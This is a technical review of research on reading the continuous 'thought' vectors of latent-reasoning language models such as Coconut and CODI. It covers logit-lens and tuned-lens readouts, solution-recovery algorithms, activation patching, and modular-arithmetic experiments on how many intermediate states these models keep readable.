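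It is less clear which vectors store results and which compute them, because later writers count the vectors differently. *Latent reasoning sprint 4* and the earlier posts in its series call the vector from the opening marker position 0, so the readable numbers fall at even positions, which they treat as storage. Another writer, who reproduced Shen and colleagues' readout on GPT-2, calls the same vector position 1, so the readable numbers fall at odd positions, which this writer treats as computation. Both cite Goyal and colleagues in support.

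The GPT-2 replication offers some evidence for its version. The unreadable positions attended most strongly to the position just before them. When a later operation needed an earlier result, it attended to the unreadable position after that result rather than the position where the result could be read. This fits the architecture, because a number that first appears in the top layer becomes available to attention only at the next latent step. On this view, a readable vector is the output of a calculation, and the next step stores the result where later steps can attend to it.

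The patching results don't distinguish between the two versions, because replacing the fifth thought changes both the output of one step and the input of the next. Accuracy would also jump after the step that takes in a result, whether that step did arithmetic or only made the number available.

*Latent reasoning sprint 4* adds that the two kinds of vector differ. Its author applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the thoughts of Cywiński and colleagues' model. Even and odd positions separated clearly along the first two directions, but the stored keys and values showed no such grouping. This separation confirms that the vectors alternate but doesn't show what either group does. Part of it may come from the format of the training data, since one unreadable vector in Walt's problem decodes to ">>", the symbol that closes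 each equation in the GSM8k-Aug traces. Aswal and colleagues found a similar alternation in models trained without CODI's method.

### Reading the thoughts with a tuned lens

The same series of posts tried to get more out of the vectors with a *tuned lens*. The ordinary logit lens can also read hidden states from the middle of the network, but the output matrix $W$ fits only the top layer, so those readings are often poor. A tuned lens learns a correction for each layer $l$ below the top:

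$$p_l = \text{softmax}\big(W(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ so that the prediction from layer $l$ matches the top layer's as closely as possible. The author trained one lens on the ordinary text positions of the public version of Cywiński and colleagues' model, using only 500 GSM8k problems.

On the team prompt, the plain logit lens gave 8 and 16. The tuned lens also gave 10 at odd positions (counting from 0), which the author reported as the final answer. The correct answer is 24, and 10 is the sum of the numbers in the question, 3 + 5 + 2, as if only two people had joined in the second round. The post doesn't say whether the model itself answered 10. If it did, the lens may have picked up a wrong answer that was forming alongside the correct intermediate values. If 10 was the author's own mistake, the match is little evidence that the tuned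 lens finds the model's final answer.

*Latent reasoning sprint 3* tried a second prompt, about a company with 600 employees where 30 percent got a promotion and 10 percent got a bonus. The expected answer is 600 − 180 − 60 = 360. The tuned lens gave 720 and 350 at the first two positions, which the author described as approximations, but it is unclear why a model computing 360 would first produce double that number. The author found no consistent layer or position for the answer and concluded that the earlier result might hold only for the team prompt. The company problem is also a poor test of fresh reasoning because the model may have seen it in training, since Shen and colleagues print it as an example from GSM8k-Aug.

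A lens trained directly on continuous thoughts read them less well than the lens trained on text. It largely copied the top-layer readout and failed on other activations. Its output also depended heavily on which thoughts it was trained on. A lens trained on positions 1, 3 and 5 produced numbers almost everywhere, even before the latent reasoning began, and one trained on positions 2, 4 and 6 mostly produced text and line breaks. With so little training data, these lenses may have learned what a typical output looks like at certain positions, so the words they produce aren't reliable evidence about a particular thought.

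Counting across many problems gave a more stable result. The correct number appeared most often at positions 2 and 4, both as the top word and among the top ten. These positions are counted from 0, so they are the third and fifth thoughts, where Cywiński and colleagues had found the intermediate values. The posts sometimes call this number the intermediate answer and sometimes the final one, so the count confirms where numbers are readable but not that the thoughts contain the solution. Entropy was highest at positions 3 and 5. The first post links this to the damage from patching "latents 3 and 5", but if those latents are counted from 1, they are positions 2 and 4 instead.

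### One small model and twenty templates

The strongest evidence here comes from swapping thoughts in one model with about a billion parameters. Researchers could repeat the tests on *codi qwen3 8b answer only*, a more recently published eight-billion-parameter model trained in the same three modes.

The problems were also unusually convenient to analyze. Each had exactly two intermediate values, so the experiments can't show how the model would arrange four or five in six thoughts. The values in the team template never exceed 200, and Llama has a single token for each, which suits the logit lens. Cywiński and colleagues say it remains open whether the method would work on problems whose intermediate steps are ambiguous or not numerical.

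Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to recover whole solutions from real GSM8k problems, which is harder because the problems vary in length and in the order of their steps. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied longer calculations and controlled the number of steps. They found the full set of intermediate values in CODI's thoughts when there were two or three steps.

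## Recovering whole solutions from arithmetic models

Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for complete solutions in the thoughts of four models: GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, each trained with Coconut and with CODI. They used 1,194 test problems from GSM8k-Aug, leaving out those whose gold trace doesn't end in the correct answer. One of their algorithms looks for a known solution in the thoughts, and the other proposes a solution and tests it.

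### Searching backwards from the answer

The first algorithm applies the logit lens to each vector and keeps the ten highest-ranked tokens. It then works backward through the gold trace from the answer. For each step, it looks for the operands in vectors before the one with the result. The solution counts as found if the algorithm locates every number in it.

In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 minutes per sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The gold trace is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. The table shows the top three tokens from Coconut on GPT-2, with the seven vectors numbered from the opening marker.

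| Vector | Top three tokens | Part of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | separator, 3, 10 | operands of 10 × 3 |
| 2 | 30, 30, 20 | result of 10 × 3 |
| 3 | end of text, full stop, "whereas" | none |
| 4 | separator, 5, 8 | operands of 5 × 8 |
| 5 | 40, 40, 44 | result of 5 × 8 |
| 6 | separator, 30, end of text | result of 10 × 3 again |
| 7 | 70, 70, 74 | final answer |

(Some numbers appear twice because GPT-2 has separate tokens for a number with and without a space before it.)

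The model answered 70, so the algorithm searches for 30 and 40. It finds 40 at the top of vector 5, and its operands 5 and 8 in vector 4. The number 30 is in both vector 6 and vector 2. The algorithm gives priority to high ranks and early positions, so it picks vector 2, then completes the solution by finding 3 and 10 in vector 1.

A model may also solve a problem correctly in a different way, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe added solutions from MultiChain GSM8k-Aug, giving each problem between one and ten known solutions, with a median of five. They also ran a more lenient search that accepts any operand stated in the question, even if it does not appear in a vector. An earlier version of their paper, which covers only GPT-2, gives the full results for problems the model answered correctly.

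| Solutions accepted | Question numbers accepted as operands | Coconut (%) | CODI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | no | 54 | 5 |
| Any known | no | 65 | 8 |
| Original only | yes | 85 | 61 |
| Any known | yes | 93 | 71 |

Llama's results were similar to those of CODI on GPT-2 with either training method. Across these three models, the search found a known solution for 65 to 71 percent of correct answers when it included numbers from the question, but for only 8 to 17 percent when it didn't.

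### Why the numbers in the question matter

The gap is large because these three models mostly store results rather than operands in their thought vectors. In another problem, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, and 4 yogurts cost $5. Over 30 days he needs 2 × 30 = 60 yogurts, or 60 ÷ 4 = 15 packs of four, which cost 5 × 15 = 75 dollars. CODI on GPT-2 gave 60 at the first vector and 15 at the third, fifth and seventh. None of the numbers 2, 30, 4 and 5 reached the top ten at any vector, so the strict search failed even though both intermediate results appeared in the right order.

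CODI can attend to the question at every step, so it has little need to copy those numbers into its thoughts. It is therefore reasonable to accept operands taken from the question, but this leaves the search with much less to find. When all the operands come from the question, only one intermediate result has to appear in the thoughts for a two-step problem, and nothing has to appear for a one-step problem. There were at most 13 such short problems per model, so they barely affect the totals. The 71 percent for CODI is good evidence that intermediate results are readable, but weaker evidence about whether the thoughts contain the calculations that produced them.

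To measure how often a solution matches by chance, Dilgren and Wiegreffe gave the algorithm five solutions from other problems with the same number of steps. It found at least one of them on only 2 to 8 percent of problems, even with question numbers.

This control is rather easy to beat, though. A solution to another problem has different operands, which Carmen's question probably doesn't contain, and usually a different answer. The published algorithm stops if the solution's answer isn't among the top ten tokens at the answer position. If Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept that rule for the random solutions, most of those solutions would have failed before the algorithm checked any thoughts. A harder control would be to combine the question's own numbers in the wrong way, for example 10 × 8 and 5 × 3 for Carmen, and measure how often those results appear.

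### Correct solutions behind wrong answers

With question numbers, the search also found a correct solution on 24 to 36 percent of the problems that the models got wrong. In one, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so she started with 100 − 40 = 60 dollars. Coconut on GPT-2 answered 140. Its second vector gave the correct 40, and in its fifth, 140 ranked first and 60 ranked eighth. The model had apparently calculated the $40 correctly and then added it to the $100 instead of subtracting it, a mistake that someone reading the vectors could have spotted.

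Dilgren and Wiegreffe's main argument that the models reason in the expected steps is that solutions are much easier to find behind correct answers than behind wrong ones. The first check accounts for part, but not all, of this difference. When the answer is correct, the right number is always at the top of the answer position. When Coconut on GPT-2 answered wrongly, the right number was in the top ten only 46.5 percent of the time, so the search could not have succeeded more often than that. It succeeded on 36 percent of all wrong answers, which is about 77 percent of those that passed the first check, compared with 93 percent for correct answers. For CODI on GPT-2, the same calculation gives about 48 percent for wrong answers, compared with 71 percent for correct ones.

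### Three places for results

Longer solutions were harder to recover. The next table shows how often recovery succeeded when the GPT-2 models answered correctly, with question numbers and any known solution accepted.

| Steps in the solution | Coconut (%) | Number of problems | CODI (%) | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 69 | 13 |
| 2 | 99 | 187 | 85 | 222 |
| 3 | 95 | 143 | 73 | 172 |
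| 4 | 79 | 47 | 50 | 88 |
| 5 | 38 | 13 | 20 | 20 |

A longer solution has more numbers that the search can miss, but this explains only part of the decline. If each of Coconut's steps were as likely to be readable as in three-step problems, about 92 percent of five-step solutions should have been complete. Only five of 13 were, or 38 percent, which is an imprecise estimate but still far too low for the extra numbers alone to explain. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the decline to a limited capacity for longer solutions.

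The five worked examples for Coconut on GPT-2 suggest a more specific reason. In all five, the results appear at vectors 2, 5 and 7. The table lists the highest-ranked number at each of these positions.

| Problem | Results in the gold trace | Vector 2 | Vector 5 | Vector 7 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmen's puzzles | 30, 40, 70 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Bailey's allowance | 40, 60 | 40 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
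| Watermelons | 36, 84, 63, 21 | 36 | 84 | 63 | 21 |
| Crabs | 36, 76, 46, 122 | 36 | 46 | 122 | 122 |
| Recycling | 6, 15, 21, 84 | 6 | 15 | 69 | 84 |

If the model has only three places for results before the answer, it can show all three intermediate results of a four-step solution, as it did for the watermelon problem. A five-step solution has four intermediate results, so one has to share a place or be left out. This limit fits the training schedule, which replaced up to three written steps with two thoughts each, but five examples chosen for illustration can't establish it.

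This layout also differs from the alternation between storing and computing that *Scratchpad Thinking* describes for CODI. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw a similar alternation in CODI on GPT-2, but no clear one in CODI on Llama and none in the Coconut models.

### Proposing a solution and testing it

The backward search is useful only to someone who already knows how to solve the problem, and it can't explain a wrong answer that comes from a wrong method. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second algorithm, called *forward chaining*, needs no reference solution.

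At each vector, the method takes the highest-ranked whole number as the presumed result of a step. It then lists every way to get that number from two or three operands by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. The operands can come from the question, from results at earlier vectors, or from the top numbers at one particular earlier vector. That vector is one position back for Coconut and two positions back for CODI, where readable numbers tend to be two positions apart.

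Many candidate steps will fit only by accident, so the algorithm tests them by editing the question. It changes one operand, recalculates the step, and checks whether the top number at the same vector changes to the new result. It does this three times for each candidate and moves on if too few tests succeed. Finally, it assembles a solution by working backwards from the step that produces the model's answer. The solution counts as verified only if every step passed.

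In the paper's example, which comes from CODI on Llama, Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy has won 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, so the answer is (22 + 17) × 10 = 390. The third vector gave 17, and the algorithm found two ways to get that number from the question.

| Change to the question | Prediction of 22 − 5 | Prediction of 5 + 22 − 10 | Number at the third vector |
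|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The sum 5 + 22 − 10 passed one of its three tests, which used the first three changes. The subtraction 22 − 5 passed all three of its tests, which used the first, second and fourth changes. The algorithm then verified 22 + 17 = 39 at the fifth vector with three successes, and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer position with two. So this solution counts as verified if each step needs one or two successes, but not if each step needs three.

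The second vector already gave the total, 39, before 17 had appeared anywhere in the readouts, which doesn't fit a simple sequence of steps. It also gave the correct totals when Ali had 23 medals (41) and when he had 21 (37). The algorithm discarded 39 because it found no way to produce it at that point. But 22 + 22 − 5 is 39, so the algorithm apparently doesn't use the same number twice. The model may have calculated the total directly, or an early layer may have calculated 17 without leaving it readable at the top layer. In either case, the algorithm's solution validly explains the numbers it used, but doesn't necessarily show the order in which the model calculated them.

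### How many solutions passed

Forward chaining only works on problems where every number in the question and the gold trace is a single token. The numbers must also all differ, so that it is clear which one to edit. Only 460 of the test problems met these conditions. They are probably easier to decode than average, because the filter removes decimals, large numbers and repeated values.

On the problems in this subset that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, the share with a verified solution depended on how many tests each step had to pass:

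| Successful tests required per step | Correct answers with a verified solution (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 93 |
| 2 of 3 | 84 |
| 3 of 3 | 67 |

The lowest threshold is too lenient. In the medals problem, it would have accepted the wrong step 5 + 22 − 10, because changing 22 to 23 affects both candidates equally. The algorithm also keeps trying candidates until one passes, which makes accidental matches more likely. Requiring all three successes is too strict, because a single error by the model would reject a correct step. The figure for the middle threshold is probably the most useful, but without a control using deliberately false steps, we don't know how many errors that threshold accepts.

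For wrong answers, the share with a verified solution was up to 62 percentage points lower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps on these problems, which makes it more likely to miscalculate. They propose treating the failure to extract a verified solution as a warning sign that the answer is less likely to be right. That could be useful, but the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model skipped steps, because the algorithm considers only steps whose arithmetic is correct. A model that carried out every step but calculated 22 + 17 as 38 would fail, since no candidate would produce 38. Wrong answers could still pass if the model misunderstood the question and then calculated correctly, as with Bailey's allowance.

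Moving from GPT-2 to the larger Llama changed CODI's share of verified solutions by at most eight points but lowered Coconut's by up to 49. Since Coconut never scored above 93 percent on GPT-2, it must have scored 44 percent or lower on Llama at the threshold with the largest drop. The early-stopping experiment showed that Coconut on Llama settles on its answer after only one or two thoughts, so its later thoughts may contain little of the solution. The backward search still found known solutions for at least 65 percent of this model's correct answers. That search accepts a number anywhere in the top ten, while forward chaining requires it to be the top number and to stay at the same vector when the question changes.

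Editing the question shows that the number in a thought depends on the right quantities, which rules out many coincidences. It doesn't show that the answer depends on the thought, because the edit also changes everything else the model calculates from the question. The patching of single values in CODI is better evidence that the answer depends on the thought.

### Where the readout fails

Some of the failures come from a limit of the logit lens, which rarely decodes thoughts to operators. In Terry's problem, a slash does appear between 60 and 15, where the solution divides by 4, but such cases were too rare to rely on. The backward search therefore ignores operators, and forward chaining tries all four. Trying every operator is practical for school arithmetic, but it would not be for a subject with hundreds of operations.

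Numbers that take several tokens are another difficulty. In the backward search, Dilgren and Wiegreffe let the first nonzero whole-number token stand for the entire number, so a 5 counts as 0.5. This recovers some correct solutions but also creates false matches. The result can be ambiguous. In the recycling problem, Grayson earns 6 cents from cans and 15 from bottles each week, or 21 × 4 = 84 cents in four weeks. The number 21 never appears, but 2100 and 210 are among the top ten at the seventh vector. The model may have stored 21 in a form that the lens distorts, or it may have calculated (6 + 15) × 4 in one step.

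A clear readout can still fail to match the reference. In the watermelon problem, Coconut's vectors gave 36, 84 and 63, as in the gold trace. The search rejected the solution because the trace writes 30 percent as 30 ÷ 100, and 100 was neither in the vectors nor in the question. In the crab problem, the model seems to have skipped 36 + 40 = 76 and added three numbers at the end. That method is valid, but the alternative solutions in MultiChain keep the original number of steps, so none matched.

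Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude from such cases that their backward search gives a lower bound on how interpretable the models are. The search certainly misses some readable solutions, but chance matches and the lenient treatment of long numbers raise the figure, so it isn't a strict lower bound. The cutoff of ten tokens also suits some models better than others. On a typical problem, the top ten tokens hold at least 90 percent of the probability for three of the models. CODI on Llama needs about 5,000 tokens to cover that much, so the search doesn't read most of its distribution.

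Forward chaining can also fail because it assumes that a model solves the edited question the same way as the original, which small models do not always do. When Izzy had 6 fewer medals instead of 5, the correct total was 38, but CODI's fifth vector gave 40, with 38 in second place, and the model answered 400 instead of 380. A test of the step 22 + 17 that used this edit would have failed, even though the step was right for the original question.

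The method must also be able to trace each step back to at least one number in the question, so it can't verify a step that relies only on general knowledge, such as 24 × 7 for the hours in a week. And it needs results that differ from step to step. If every step ends in "true" or "false", one can't tell from a changed result which step changed it, so the method can't handle most logic problems.

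### Comparing thoughts with written steps

Comparing entire vectors instead of individual words avoids the restriction to single tokens. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* with larger models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, trained with Coconut and CODI and using six thoughts. For 1,000 problems from the GSM8K training set, they compared the top-layer hidden state at the end of each written step with the average of a few neighboring thoughts, which they matched to the step by a rule of thumb.

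Their first measure, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), asks whether problems with similar thoughts also have similar written-step states. Let $Z$ be a table with one averaged thought per row, and $C$ the table of the corresponding written-step states, both shifted so that every column averages zero. Then

$$\text{CKA}(Z, C) = \frac{\lVert Z^\top C \rVert_F^2}{\lVert Z^\top Z \rVert_F \, \lVert C^\top C \rVert_F}$$

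where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. Chang and colleagues describe their scores as strong, but they give no baseline, and this measure badly needs one. They calculated it on batches of 64 steps, while the vectors in the 8B models have 4,096 entries. For two unrelated sets of $N$ random vectors with $d$ independent entries, the expected score is about

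$$\frac{1}{1 + N/d}$$

which is 0.98 for these values. With so many dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular to each other. In both sets, each vector then resembles only itself, and the measure treats this as a shared structure. Real hidden states vary mainly along a smaller number of directions, so unrelated ones would score lower, but nobody can tell how much lower without testing it. Pairing each thought with a written step from a different problem would provide the missing comparison.

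A high score would also not show whether the model can use the information. *Similarity of neural networks representations* (2026) explains that linear CKA does not change when the representations are rotated or their overall scale changes. Rotating all the thoughts would therefore not change the score, but it would give the model's next layer inputs it had never learned to process.

For the second measure, Chang and colleagues trained a linear map to turn a thought into the corresponding written-step state. The map raised the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, by 0.61 compared with leaving the thoughts unchanged. The map could achieve this without any information about individual steps. If all written-step states were close to (10, 0), with one at (10, 1) and another at (10, −1), those two would have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and a map that sent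 every thought to (10, 0) would look very accurate. In Chang and colleagues' plots, the thoughts and written states form separate groups before the mapping and overlap after it, which is what a shift common to all thoughts would produce. The average written-step state would be a better baseline than the unchanged thoughts.

The third measure is close to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's approach. Chang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the averaged thoughts and compared the result with the words of the written step. The top token was correct 38 percent of the time. That is far better than random guessing from a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, but digits and equals signs are so common in written solutions that always guessing the same one might also do fairly well.

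Chang and colleagues call the relationship correlational, and went on to alter the thoughts directly. Part of the correlation must come from the question, because the thoughts and the written steps both depend on it. A thought about Carmen's crosswords could resemble the written step 10 × 3 = 30 because both contain traces of crosswords, minutes and the number 10, even if the thought didn't contain 30. Comparing the thought with the written step 5 × 8 = 40 from the same problem would help show whether it contains 30, since that step shares the question but not the result.

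## CODI on calculations of increasing length

School word problems vary in length and often have several valid solutions, so researchers can't predict exactly which numbers a thought should contain. Liang and Pan avoided both difficulties by training CODI on a bare calculation whose length they could set. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that each of these calculations has only one valid sequence of intermediate results, all of them small integers.

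### The task

The first input is the starting state. Each step multiplies the state by the next input, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = (s_{t-1}\, x_t + 1) \bmod 50$$

The inputs lie between 1 and 49. With the inputs 7, 3 and 4, the first step gives the intermediate state, 7 × 3 + 1 = 22. The second step gives 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, and the answer is 39, the remainder when 89 is divided by 50.

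Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) introduced the task in *Iteration Head* to study written reasoning, using remainders after division by 11. They wanted problems that are hard to answer at once but easy to solve in steps. A transformer that answers directly has only as many rounds of attention as it has layers. If it writes down each state, two layers are enough, because it can read the latest state from its own text and repeat the same update. The first layer locates the end of the input, the second uses that position to fetch the next input, and the feedforward network calculates the new state.

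A latent reasoning model could likewise store one state in each thought vector. To test whether CODI does this, Liang and Pan trained a transformer with only three layers and two attention heads per layer. The model used six thoughts and trained on 2,500 problems of each length. In its role as teacher, it learned to write out the states.

### Two steps, two routes

In two-step problems, the intermediate state was readable at all six thoughts. The logit lens gave it a mean probability of 0.36 to 0.71, depending on the position, compared with 0.02 for guessing among 50 values. Linear probes gave consistent results. The last input was hardly readable in the thoughts, but it was readable at the closing marker and at the position that produces the answer. Attention maps showed that this is because several heads at the answer position attend directly to the last input in the question.

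The model therefore gets the numbers for the last step from two places. In the example, 22 comes from the thoughts and 4 comes directly from the question. The model multiplies them at the answer position, after the latent reasoning has ended. CODI's thoughts on word problems likewise held the intermediate results but not the final answer.

To test the two routes, Liang and Pan doubled one input of a problem the model had solved, then patched in vectors from the original run, one position at a time. If the 3 in the example becomes 6, the intermediate state changes to 43 and the answer to 23. A patch succeeds if it restores 39. When they doubled the last input instead, patching the thoughts restored almost nothing, as expected if the thoughts don't carry the 4. Patching the answer position restored the answer, but this is weaker evidence, because any answer the model is about to give has to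 be present there by the top layer.

They also blocked attention from the answer position to the two markers and all six thoughts. Accuracy fell from 100 to 3.8 percent, which is no better than guessing from the last input alone. They then unblocked one position at a time. The table compares these results with those from patching after the second input was changed.

| Position | Answers restored by patching (%) | Accuracy when only this position is unblocked (%) |
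|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 100 | 4.9 |
| Thought 1 | about 80 | 87 |
| Thought 2 | about 70 | 97 |
| Thought 3 | 0 | 94 |
| Thought 4 | 0 | 80 |
| Thought 5 | 0 | 47 |
| Thought 6 | 0 | 28 |
| Closing marker | 0 | 4 |

At the opening marker, the model has read the question but hasn't yet taken a latent step. Since patching that position restores every answer, the model has apparently calculated 22 by then, or at least gathered what it needs to do so. But the answer position can't get the number from there, probably again because a number formed near the top of the network becomes available to attention only at the next latent step. After the first latent step, accuracy rises from 4.9 to 87 percent. So for two-step problems, the first latent step seems to make a finished result available, and the other five mostly repeat it.

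The intermediate state stays readable from the third thought on, although patching there has no effect. The blocking experiment shows that the model can use at least the copies in the third and fourth thoughts, since it can answer most problems from either thought alone. Patching there probably fails because the first two thoughts still contain the wrong value, 43, and the answer position relies on them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying a vector from a correct run into a faulty one tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the behavior. A vector that fails this test can still contain information the model can use.

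A restored answer could also come from a general repair of the damaged run, so Liang and Pan swapped vectors between pairs of intact problems with the same last input. A partner for the example would be 5, 2 and 4, with the intermediate state 11 and the answer 45. The model gave the partner's answer in 90.1 percent of cases when the swap was at the opening marker, 80.1 percent at the first thought, 71.5 percent at the second, and only 0.5 percent at the fifth. The swapped vector might carry the 5 and the 2 separately instead of their result, but together with the logit lens results, the swaps are good evidence that the early thoughts pass on the intermediate state and that the answer depends on it.

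### Three steps and more

With a fourth input, 6, the example has two intermediate states, 22 and 39, and the last step is 39 × 6 + 1 = 235, which leaves 35 as the answer. On such three-step problems, both intermediate states were readable in the right order. The first appeared early in the thoughts, and the second was clearest at the closing marker.

Patching showed the same order. After a change to either of the first two inputs, patching the early thoughts restored many of the answers. After a change to the third input, recovery was strongest at the closing marker, and after a change to the fourth, at the answer position. The model does reason step by step, as Liang and Pan say, but it seems to do little of the arithmetic in the six latent steps. It has the first result when the thoughts begin, gets the second around the time they end, and calculates the answer afterwards. Both states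 were readable in most training runs, but in some only the second was.

In problems with four or more steps, the full sequence of intermediate states was no longer readable. Usually only the last state was readable, and sometimes the last two. In a five-step problem, for example, the third of the four intermediate states appeared in the early thoughts and the fourth in the late ones. The last intermediate state was still readable even with 31 steps.

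Liang and Pan varied the number of thoughts from one to 20, layers from two to seven, and heads from two to eight. Even with 20 thoughts, the model didn't produce a longer sequence of readable states on the 31-step problems, so having too few thoughts doesn't explain the short sequence. The model must have some way to reach a late state without forming the earlier ones in its thoughts.

### How a model can ignore early inputs

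Such a shortcut is possible because the modulus, the number to divide by, is 50. Suppose the next input is 10 and the current state is either 2 or 7. The products, 20 and 70, both leave a remainder of 20 after division by 50, so from then on it makes no difference which state it was. The input 10 merges the 50 possible states into five. If the modulus is 53, the products leave 20 and 17, so the two states remain distinct. Because 53 is prime, no input from 1 to 52 merges two states.

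Merging quickly adds up. If a problem with modulus 50 ends in the inputs 10 and 15, and $s$ is the state before them, the answer is

$$(10s + 1) \times 15 + 1 = 150s + 16$$

Since 150 is a multiple of 50, the remainder is 16 whatever $s$ was, so the model can ignore everything before the last two inputs. In general, if the product of the last few inputs is a multiple of the modulus, nothing earlier can affect the answer. With a prime modulus this never happens, so every input matters, however long the problem is.

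Liang and Pan arrived at this explanation after training models with every modulus from 41 to 50 on problems with up to 32 inputs. With prime moduli, accuracy was very low and the last intermediate state was no longer readable in the thoughts. Changing the constant that each step adds from 1 to 3 or 4 had no such effect. They argue that composite (non-prime) moduli favor a model that concentrates on the end of the calculation because many inputs merge states, as 29 of the 49 possible inputs do with modulus 50.

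The table gives their accuracy figures. The second column is derived from the task's rule. It shows the average number of random inputs, counting back from the last, that must be multiplied together to get a multiple of the modulus.

| Modulus | Final inputs that matter, on average | CODI (%) | Direct answer (%) | Written steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6.0 | 91.1 | 45.6 | 100 |
| 45 | 7.8 | 67.1 | 39.9 | 100 |
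| 42 | 9.1 | 66.4 | 35.7 | 100 |
| 50 | 10.4 | 44.0 | 25.8 | 100 |
| 44 | 14.8 | 34.2 | 18.4 | 97.3 |
| 49 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 8.5 | 100 |
| 46 | 45.1 | 16.7 | 5.9 | 93.6 |
| 41 (prime) | all | 8.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 43 (prime) | all | 8.6 | 5.3 | 28.7 |
| 47 (prime) | all | 8.3 | 2.1 | 90.9 |

CODI's accuracy falls steadily as more of the inputs affect the answer. This pattern also holds among non-prime moduli, such as 45 and 46. More than half of the possible inputs for 46 merge states, a larger share than for 45, yet CODI does far worse with 46. The first even input reduces the 46 states to 23, and further even inputs merge nothing more. Only the input 23 can then merge the remaining states into one, and it comes up on average once in 45 draws, so 46 is almost as hard for a model as a prime.

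The 8 or 9 percent score on prime moduli may not mean the model can do any long calculations. If each length from one to 32 inputs counts equally, a model that solves only the two shortest lengths and guesses on the rest would score about 8 percent.

Ranking the composite moduli by score gives the same order for the direct-answer model as for CODI, so merging makes the task easier for transformers with or without continuous thoughts. CODI scores higher at every modulus, often by a factor of about two. Its continuous thoughts may be responsible, but CODI also learned to write out the states during training, and the direct-answer model didn't, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

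Writing out the steps mostly removes the difficulty, because the model then makes only one update at a time. The 28.7 percent for modulus 43 is an exception that merging can't explain, since 41 is also prime and gave 100 percent. The most likely cause is a failed training run, which is a reason not to read much into small differences elsewhere in the table.

### Merging without multiplication

To check that the effect doesn't depend on multiplication, Liang and Pan replaced the inputs with eight fixed, randomly generated lookup tables. Each table assigns a next state to each of 50 states, and a problem specifies a starting state and a list of tables to apply. Some tables are one-to-one, so different states stay different, while others map several states to the same next state. They could control how much of the history mattered by changing the share of one-to-one tables.

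| Steps | All tables merge states | Some tables merge states | No table merges states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | full sequence readable | full sequence readable | full sequence readable |
| 5 | full sequence readable | mainly late states readable | sequence breaks down |
| 7 and 9 | last state readable | last state readable | last state not readable |

The results for long problems match those with multiplication. The model can keep track of a late state when tables merge states, but otherwise the readable trace disappears.

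With eight one-to-one tables, CODI formed readable intermediate states on problems of up to four steps, but with the prime modulus 41, it had no reliable trace even at two steps. The lack of merging can't account for this difference, because every input matters in both tasks and a two-step problem has only one intermediate state to carry. The model may have had trouble learning a single update. Eight tables with 50 entries each contain 400 facts, while multiplication modulo 41 has 1,640 combinations of 40 inputs and 41 states. Modulo 50 has even more combinations, but merging makes many of the results repeat. Liang and Pan also conclude that the breaking point isn't a fixed number of steps but depends on how hard the task is for a given model and amount of training.

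Some of the unreadable states may also be present in a form that the logit lens misses. This is unlikely for the models with prime moduli, because they usually get the answer wrong. CODI does solve long problems with composite moduli, and for these the logit lens results don't rule out that the model tracks earlier states while it reads the question.

### Where the readable states come from

Liang and Pan also removed terms from CODI's loss and retrained the model on 31-step problems with modulus 50. Without the term that matches the student's hidden state to the teacher's, the last intermediate state remained readable, and the model still used the direct route for the last input. When they also stopped training the model to write out the states, the late thoughts no longer reliably contained the last intermediate state.

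This is further evidence that readable thoughts come from learning to write the steps. Teacher and student are the same network, so training the teacher to write states also shapes the vectors the student uses, even without the term that matches the two. The matching term mattered much more for accuracy in Shen and colleagues' GPT-2 on word problems, but they measured something different, and a three-layer model on a synthetic task may not need it.

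A transformer can also form readable intermediate states without continuous thoughts or written steps. Liang and Pan trained a three-layer model to answer directly, and on five-step problems each intermediate state became readable in the question, at the position of the next input. This pattern almost disappeared in a five-layer model. Three layers are too few to make five updates one after another, but a model can combine neighboring updates first. For example, multiplying by 3 and adding 1, then multiplying by 4 and adding 1, is the same as multiplying by 12 and adding 5. A sequence of readable states therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model calculated each state from the previous one. Aswal and colleagues argue more generally that readable patterns establish a mechanism only when combined with matched controls and causal tests.

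## The same patterns in models without vector feedback

Liang and Pan's direct-answer transformer had readable intermediate states without using continuous thoughts. Aswal and colleagues tested whether two well-known patterns could also appear in models that lack the feature credited with producing them. These patterns were the parallel search that Hao and colleagues saw in Coconut and the intermediate numbers that Shen and colleagues saw in CODI.

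### Six versions of GPT-2

Aswal and colleagues started from the pretrained GPT-2 and trained separate models for ProsQA and GSM8k-Aug.

| Model | Input at the thought positions | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | the model's previous vector | removes written steps in stages |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | the model's previous vector | same stages, but 30 percent of updates come from a stage other than the current one |
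| Pause tokens | learned embeddings, the same for every problem | removes written steps in stages |
| CODI | a transformed copy of the previous vector | matches the state after written reasoning |
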